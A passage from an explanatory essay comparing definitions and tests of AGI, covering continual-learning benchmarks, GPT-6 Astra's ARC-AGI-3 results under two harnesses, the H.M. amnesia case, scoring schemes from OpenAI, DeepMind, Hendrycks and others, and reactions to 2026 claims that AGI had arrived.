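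*AhaBench* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, keeps the final test the same and varies the experience that comes before it. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.57 points. But when hints were taken away, every model lost much of the gain it had shown with them. The models seem to have been better at following guidance than at turning it into their own understanding.

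Other benchmarks give agents longer to learn. Epoch AI has models play the card game Earthborne Rangers ten times and counts only the last two attempts, so they can use the first eight to explore. The models can keep specific information after their context is compacted only by writing notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to research. An agent works through a series of machine-learning projects, and the benchmark measures whether the earlier ones change how it approaches the later ones.

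### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Recent evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons:

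| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the "high" setting, Astra scored 45 points higher with the adapter than in the standard harness, and the run cost less than half as much. Even at the "none" setting, it did far better with the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Keeping its earlier work helped it more than thinking for longer.

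OpenAI had already found the reason in July 2026, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same pattern.

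ARC Prize still reports both scores, because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep. But the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next.

The scores measure how much memory helps within a task, because everything the adapter preserves helps with the game in progress. They don't show whether Astra plays its fiftieth game better because it played the first forty-nine. Testing that would require comparing runs with and without the earlier games, as in Continual Learning Bench. Astra learns quickly during a game, but its weights don't change. In Ruth's case, the equivalent result would be that her assistant gets much more done in a day if it doesn't have to start again after every sentence, though it might be no better at reading the letters in April than it was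 in March.

### Is continual learning the missing piece?

Patel based his view on building AI tools for his podcast rather than on benchmarks. By June 2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better. He thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, study their own failures and improve with practice. He expected that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

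By December 2025, Patel had come to treat learning on the job as close to a necessary condition for AGI. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies were paying for elaborate training in how to use web browsers and spreadsheets, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models don't soon learn on the job by themselves, "AGI is not imminent".

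Hassabis agrees that something is missing. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". But his list of unsolved problems that April also included other items, so he sees continual learning as one of several missing pieces.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that something other than learning on the job was holding AI back at most useful tasks. The coding agents of June 2025 couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, but no company had made that easy to use.

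Progress since then mostly supports Greenblatt. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could work alone for hours, and Claude was leading some of Anthropic's AI research. Neither required solving continual learning. But Patel's narrower point still stands. He wanted an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. A model that can work alone for hours may still begin each of those months understanding the channel and audience no better than when it started.

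Greenblatt also thinks the gap between AI and human learning is one of degree. People are better at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn more from each attempt. If that is right, continual learning may arrive through many small improvements, without a single breakthrough that shows when it arrived.

### Does anybody think memory would be enough?

No prominent researcher or executive seems to believe that adding memory to a chatbot would make it AGI. Patel came closest in his June 2025 essay, where he wrote that an AI that could learn as it worked might quickly become a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. Its copies could do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job at once.

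Patel's claim involves more than memory, because he had in mind a model that already knows a great deal and can also learn any job as well as a person can. Greenblatt accepted the argument but added that the process might be slow if learning from few examples took a lot of computing power. Patel became more cautious in a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected companies to release partial versions first and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, so he didn't expect runaway gains for whoever made the first breakthrough.

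ChatGPT passed the weak version of the memory test in 2024, when it began saving notes about its users. The models behind it at the time were known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Better recall wouldn't have fixed that or enabled them to prove a theorem or run a business.

Continual learning isn't enough either. Spam filters have learned from their users' corrections for more than twenty years, and they can still only sort email. Patel's imagined AI would be general because it could learn any job.

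### The patient who couldn't form new memories

Memory might be necessary for AGI even if it isn't sufficient. The best-known evidence against this is the case of Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but for the rest of his life H.M. could form hardly any new memories of facts or events. He could hold a sensible conversation but would forget it minutes later.

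Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described H.M. in a 1957 paper, which Behrouz and colleagues cite when they compare language models to people with his kind of amnesia. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. If H.M. was generally intelligent, then forgetting each conversation doesn't by itself disqualify a machine. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, similarly mentions people who lose language through brain damage but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

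A defender of the memory test can't distinguish H.M. from a language model by pointing to his 27 years of ordinary learning, because the model has also learned a great deal before its weights stop changing.

A better objection is that people take an IQ test in a single sitting, so the test would hardly detect an inability to learn over weeks. Greenblatt says many people count how fast someone picks up a job as part of intelligence. On that view, H.M. had lost something important that his score didn't reflect.

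H.M. may have lost more than memory. Before he founded DeepMind, Hassabis studied other patients with damage to the hippocampus. They had trouble imagining new scenes as well as recalling old ones, according to the hosts of a Stanford interview with him, McDowell (2026). The finding suggests that memory and imagination depend on some of the same brain mechanisms in people. They might not share mechanisms in a machine, since engineers can add a store of notes without changing anything else.

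H.M. could also still gain lasting skills through practice, which today's assistants cannot do. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although each time he had no memory of having done it before. Ruth's assistant, by contrast, can look up every lesson but may still lack the skill.

H.M.'s case shows that someone can be intelligent without remembering yesterday, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without any lasting learning. He kept a normal IQ after the operation, yet he never lived independently or held an ordinary job. A machine like him might therefore count as AGI under a definition based on intelligence, but not under one based on work.

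## What do definitions based on breadth, work and learning add?

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". H.M. would fail this definition too, but so would everyone else, because no one can do most kinds of work, let alone better than the people who do them for a living.

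### Work

The charter defines AGI in terms of work that somebody would pay for. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit this definition with focusing on what a system can do, however it does it, and with using economic value, which people can try to measure.

But the charter gives no procedure for measuring it, and "most" is ambiguous. Suppose an economy employs 60 cleaners on $20,000 a year, 30 clerks on $40,000 and 10 surgeons on $300,000. An AI that outperformed the cleaners and clerks would beat 90 per cent of the workers but cover only 44 per cent of the work, measured by wages. It's also unclear whether physical work such as cleaning counts. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests the company didn't mean to include it.

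Small differences in wording can change forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are out of date, but the 69-year gap is still striking, because it is hard to see what work would be left for people once machines did every task better and more cheaply.

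Morris and colleagues object to the charter's definition for two reasons. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value, so under that definition a law against AI doctors could delay AGI without changing what any AI can do. They prefer to define AGI by what a system could do if people allowed it.

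Prices cause another problem. When a machine can do a job for almost nothing, the job's market value usually falls, so work that machines can't do becomes a larger share of the economy's "valuable work". An AI could keep improving and still be unable to do half of this work. Fixing the list of jobs at some date, such as 2018, would solve this, but the charter doesn't.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a simpler test based on money. An AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within several months. Anyone could check the result, but an AI could pass by making a lucky bet. Morris and colleagues point out that the test covers much less than the charter does, and that a system whose only target is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

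### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions, including the charter's, before proposing their own. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it can do that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT |
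| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

"Levels of AGI" suggests that "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier uses of the term, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". The paper doesn't require an AGI to perform physical tasks. It doesn't require autonomy either, because a company could build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool, so it grades autonomy on a separate scale. It does require the ability to learn new skills, since nobody can train a system in advance for everything people might want from it.

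The "Competent" level is more demanding than it sounds, because a person who met it across most cognitive tasks would be exceptional. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so the system's translations have to match those of the median translator and its contracts those of the median contract lawyer.

The main weakness is that nobody can yet carry out the test. As Scientific American points out, the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must pass to count as general. Morris and colleagues suspect that the pass mark should be very high but below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are uneven too. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Until one exists, a claim of AGI is easier to refute than to confirm, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

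Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality by itself:

- **G.0:** no ability in any domain.
- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game.
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks.
- **G.3:** several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
- **G.4:** most domains of human thought.
- **G.5:** all of them.

AlphaGo is at G.1, and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2. The car has more autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality, which helps explain why Adam, the yeast robot, could work almost alone without being anything like an AGI. However, the scale is coarse, since ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3. To decide when a system has reached G.4, someone would have to count the domains of human thought, and it isn't obvious whether law is one domain or several.

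### Did AGI arrive in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that it had. Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument to Musser in September 2026. It goes roughly like this:

1. Generality and level of ability are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, so a system could also be general but weak.
2. Language models train on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world.
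3. The models of 2023 could therefore do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do, and the range of possible requests was open-ended.
4. So they were already general intelligences, though often poor ones.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a system must also perform well. In their view, a model that can write code or do sums, but not reliably, isn't general enough. They classify the models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI".

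There is little disagreement about what the models could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig seem right that the models were general in a way that no chess program was. But AGI usually means roughly human-level ability as well as breadth, and the models of 2023 often fell below that level. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", so perhaps it shouldn't matter so much. Still, dating AGI to 2023 has a practical drawback, because the word would no longer mark any of the changes that people now use it to predict.

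Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects on different grounds. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Human-level results therefore wouldn't satisfy him if a machine had to be trained on text from across the internet to achieve them.

### All the abilities of the brain

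Two later definitions from Google DeepMind are based on mental abilities instead of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten faculties mentioned earlier. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

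Testers first give the system many unpublished tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten scores, each with a margin of error.

Burnell and colleagues don't specify which profile would make a system AGI. They say a system that beats the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This understates the system's ability, because very few people are above the median at everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

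The main obstacle is a lack of good tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

According to Constantin, the DeepMind Institute's launch essay from September 2026 defines AGI more briefly, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay says current systems still fail at some basic tasks but predicts that those gaps will close soon. Shane Legg, one of the institute's directors, said that month that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

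Because the institute's definition requires "all the capabilities of the brain", a few stubborn gaps would disqualify a system. They wouldn't under the 2023 levels, which Legg also co-wrote, because those require a system to do well only on most tasks. But the institute's definition doesn't specify whose brain. The standard is high but imaginable if it means the brains of ordinary adults, like those in Burnell and colleagues' sample, and far higher if it means Einstein's, which is closer to what Hassabis has in mind.

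### Testing a machine like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts methods from psychologists, who have measured human abilities for more than a century. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Researchers built the theory by looking for patterns in people's scores on many different tests.

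*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the theory includes 16 broad abilities and that the list for machines leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Smell and touch are among those left out. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten components 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
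| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores don't cover the models of late 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper describes the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a newer model, but two graders might reach different totals.

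The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The example tasks include repeating an address the user mentioned earlier that day, summarising the ending of a draft novel from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. A good file of notes would help with all three, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long context windows as "capability contortions", which use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An assistant with excellent notes might therefore do well on Burnell and colleagues' memory faculty but get little credit from Hendrycks and colleagues.

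The equal weights are also debatable. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse earns one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 with a zero for memory storage and have a kind of amnesia that badly impairs it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the averaging itself is at fault, because it lets brilliance in one area make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages:

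M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For two scores of 90 and 10, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean, 30, as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, 18, when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (one point higher than in the table above) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

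Fourati's complaint is fair, but his numbers are sensitive to how he handles zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had chosen a number a thousand times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would have doubled. He also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. This is weak support, since the two scales have no common unit.

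A deeper doubt is whether human tests should be used on machines at all. People who score high on one kind of mental test usually score high on others, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do. For example, the quality of GPT-5's memory could not be inferred from its ten out of ten for mathematics. Testing ten abilities separately reduces this problem, though each test still samples only part of an ability.

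Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She points out that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly because their minds change easily, which also makes them bad at long-term planning. If she is right, a single total score is misleading, but a profile of separate abilities could still be useful.

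### How efficiently does it learn?

The AI researcher François Chollet has a different objection to tests of skill. He argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can make a system good at almost any task with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge.

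Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to measure this. In its original form, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) makes clear that "skill acquisition" here means working out a rule within one task. The benchmark therefore doesn't test continual learning, such as learning over weeks.

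*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the ARC-AGI benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but AI has caught up with each version faster than the last. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. Models have since come close to the maximum score. On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent under tight limits on computing. By April 2026, IntuitionLabs listed several systems above 80 per cent and one at 97.9 per cent.

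ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games described earlier, comes closer to Chollet's definition because it compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. In March, its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), called it the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind. By September, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a near-perfect score in one of the benchmark's two harnesses.

Models' success on benchmarks shows how hard Chollet's definition is to apply, but doesn't refute it. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even careful sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable once developers train on data aimed at them, because a model may then have learned a skill before the test rather than during it. *PotARCin* addresses a related worry by checking whether a model that solves a puzzle can also apply the puzzle's rule to closely related problems.

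What counts as experience also matters. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions in the game but not the trillions of words that a model was trained on, which Bach would presumably count. People also come to the game with years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution, so there is no obvious starting point for a fair comparison.

### A formula for intelligence

The most general definition of all comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

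Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean:

- **π** is the agent, such as a person or a program. It takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a guessing game with two coins.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
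- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts four times as much as one with a 12-bit description. An agent that earns the full reward only in the simpler environment therefore outscores, by four to three, an agent that earns half the reward there and the full reward in the more complex one.

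Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. IQ tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

The formula's main attraction is that it applies equally to an insect, a person and a superintelligence, because it doesn't refer to jobs, school subjects or humans. But nobody can calculate the result, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a companion paper from 2007, suggests testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with something computable.

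Even a perfect calculation wouldn't settle whether a system was AGI, because the formula gives a score but no pass mark. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Most of the environments in E have nothing to do with human life, so a high score wouldn't show that a system could do a person's job.

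### One system, three definitions

A hypothetical system called Quill knows a great deal and reasons well but remembers nothing from one day to the next. It earns full marks on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' components and zero for long-term memory storage. In this example, the world's cognitive work consists of 200 tasks. Quill does 150 of them better than nearly any skilled person, because each takes less than a day. It fails the other 50, which require weeks of getting to know a client or a project and account for 60 per cent of all wages.

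| Definition | Quill's result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90 out of 100 | No |
| Levels of AGI | Competent or better at 75 per cent of tasks | Yes, if "most" means more than half |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at 40 per cent of work by wages | No |

Now suppose engineers give Quill a file of notes, and with its help Quill outperforms people at 30 of the 50 long tasks. It now does 90 per cent of all the tasks. If the long tasks all pay the same, it also does 76 per cent of the work by wages, so it passes the charter's test, which it failed without the notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might still give it zero for memory storage, on the grounds that the notes only hide the weakness.

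Without the notes, Quill is rather like H.M., who had a normal IQ but would have lost most of the ten points for memory storage.

### What each group leaves out

The broader definitions cover many abilities that the science and self-improvement tests leave out. A system could find new genes, quadruple the pace of chemistry or write a better successor without being able to follow a film, notice that a customer is upset or know when to ask for help. Such a system couldn't do an office manager's job. Testing it on Burnell and colleagues' faculties would reveal these gaps, and the charter's definition would at least take into account the jobs it couldn't do.

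However, a system could match an ordinary adult in every faculty and never discover anything. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list because judging whether a new idea is good is so subjective, and they test related abilities such as flexible thinking instead. The charter's definition covers scientists, but they do only a small part of the world's paid work, so an AI could meet the definition without replacing any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research without people. They say that some such strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

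These definitions overlap mainly on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their points to memory storage alone, Burnell and colleagues list memory and learning as separate faculties, and Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills. Chollet's definition centres on learning, but a system that forgot each game after finishing it could still get a perfect score on his benchmark.

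## Can one system pass some tests and fail others?

Quill, the imaginary system with no long-term memory, counts as AGI under one definition but not under two others. The four newer tests can disagree even more, because each concerns a single ability. For each test, it is possible to describe a system that passes it and fails the other three:

- **Autonomous discovery:** a theorem prover that finds and proves new results without hints. Its owner runs it once a year and wipes its memory afterwards. It can't change its own program, and one theorem a year makes no difference to the pace of science.
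- **Research acceleration:** a program that simulates experiments in chemistry and biology so accurately that laboratories hardly need to do them. It has no ideas of its own, keeps nothing between runs and is useless for AI research. But if experiments take up most of the time in those sciences, it could quadruple the world's rate of discovery.
- **Self-improvement:** an optimiser that adjusts the settings of its own training program, trains a successor and hands over if the successor does the job better. It uses only known techniques, and each generation starts without any record of earlier attempts.
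- **Memory:** a personal assistant that remembers its owner's allergies, birthdays and half-written letters for years, but discovers nothing.

The prover, the simulator and the optimiser are too narrow for anyone to call them AGI, and the assistant may store information well without being intelligent.

The theorem prover also shows that the four tests can't all be right as they stand. It makes discoveries, which is enough to qualify it as AGI under the discovery test, but it can't improve itself, which is enough to rule it out under the self-improvement test. Anyone who wants to keep both tests would have to argue that any machine capable of real discovery could also improve itself.

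### When passing one test makes another likely

In practice, one system often has several of these abilities. A system that can make discoveries can also speed up research, because software is easy to copy. The prover's owner could run 10,000 copies all year, which might well quadruple the number of new theorems. In biology, the number of laboratories would soon limit what 10,000 copies could do.

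A system that made discoveries in several unrelated fields could probably improve AI too, since AI research is one of the easier sciences for a machine to enter. A tool that sped up every field would also speed up AI research.

Self-improvement is a weaker sign of the other abilities. A self-improving system gets better only at what it is scored on, so it could improve for years without learning any chemistry.

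Memory and self-improvement overlap in a less obvious way. If Ruth's assistant learned to read her grandfather's handwriting through practice, it would have made itself more capable. The strong version of the memory test, taken literally, is therefore a kind of self-improvement test, although I. J. Good had a much more dramatic kind of self-improvement in mind.

### What Brockman and Huang said

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the best real case for comparing the tests because prominent people said it was AGI. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman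 says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide but added, "I think we're there."

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to a post calling Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" by the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, so he was not a neutral judge.

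The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Reporters supplied different definitions for Brockman's claim. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) connected it to the charter's definition, while Constantin used "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web says Brockman used that phrase himself, but none of his quoted remarks contains it.

Brockman supported his view by stressing that Astra can operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. This ability fits the charter's definition better than it fits any of the four tests. Altman had stressed invention when he previewed the same model to customers. He has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

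### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, a research association that Ben Goertzel helped found, published a report on the two claims. It compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years. The tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; the Lovelace test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain; the coffee test; and the Nilsson employment test, which is based on doing people's jobs.

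The report's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for Astra on the imitation game and the Lovelace test. The AGI Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. Most of the evidence came from newer benchmarks. The table below compares the main results with the best Claude scores in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra | Best Claude model listed |
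|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using desktop software | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

These scores don't show how well people would do on the same tasks. The OSWorld figure also covers only tasks that work offline and includes partial credit. Even so, Astra's results are very uneven. It scored near the maximum on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks but less than half on a benchmark of professional work.

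Astra's overall lead was also small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Astra was behind, 164 to 167. A two-point overall lead seems too small to count Astra as AGI but not Claude Fable 5.1.

### Gary Marcus and the ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage bet that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of them:

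1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
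7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize standard with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-standard screenplays with as little help.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries with as little help.
10. Turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than AGI. This matters because the pass mark is eight, and only seven of the tasks call for ordinary or professional skill. To pass, a system must also produce work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, a standard almost no human could meet.

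Marcus and Brundage described success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Passing their test is therefore close to a sufficient condition for AGI, but failing it wouldn't show that Astra isn't AGI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task, and its work formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, but these don't give it a score on the test. Marcus's complaint about Huang doesn't depend on the ten tasks, and it was justified.

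### Other replies

Shane Legg, who called the claim premature, works for Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary, so he has less reason than most to care exactly when a model reaches it.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark Brockman had boasted about, said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement on ARC Prize's puzzle games, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they can't show that a system could learn any human skill. ARC Prize is now exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which are close to two of the four tests.

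According to Franzen, Nvidia had also reported a perfect score on the benchmark's public games in August, using its own agent system. A near-perfect score may therefore reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself. Astra's score depended heavily on whether the harness saved the model's earlier reasoning.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such failures would count against Astra only if an AGI has to match all human abilities. Under a definition that requires only most of them, a system could fail at a few things a child can do and still pass.

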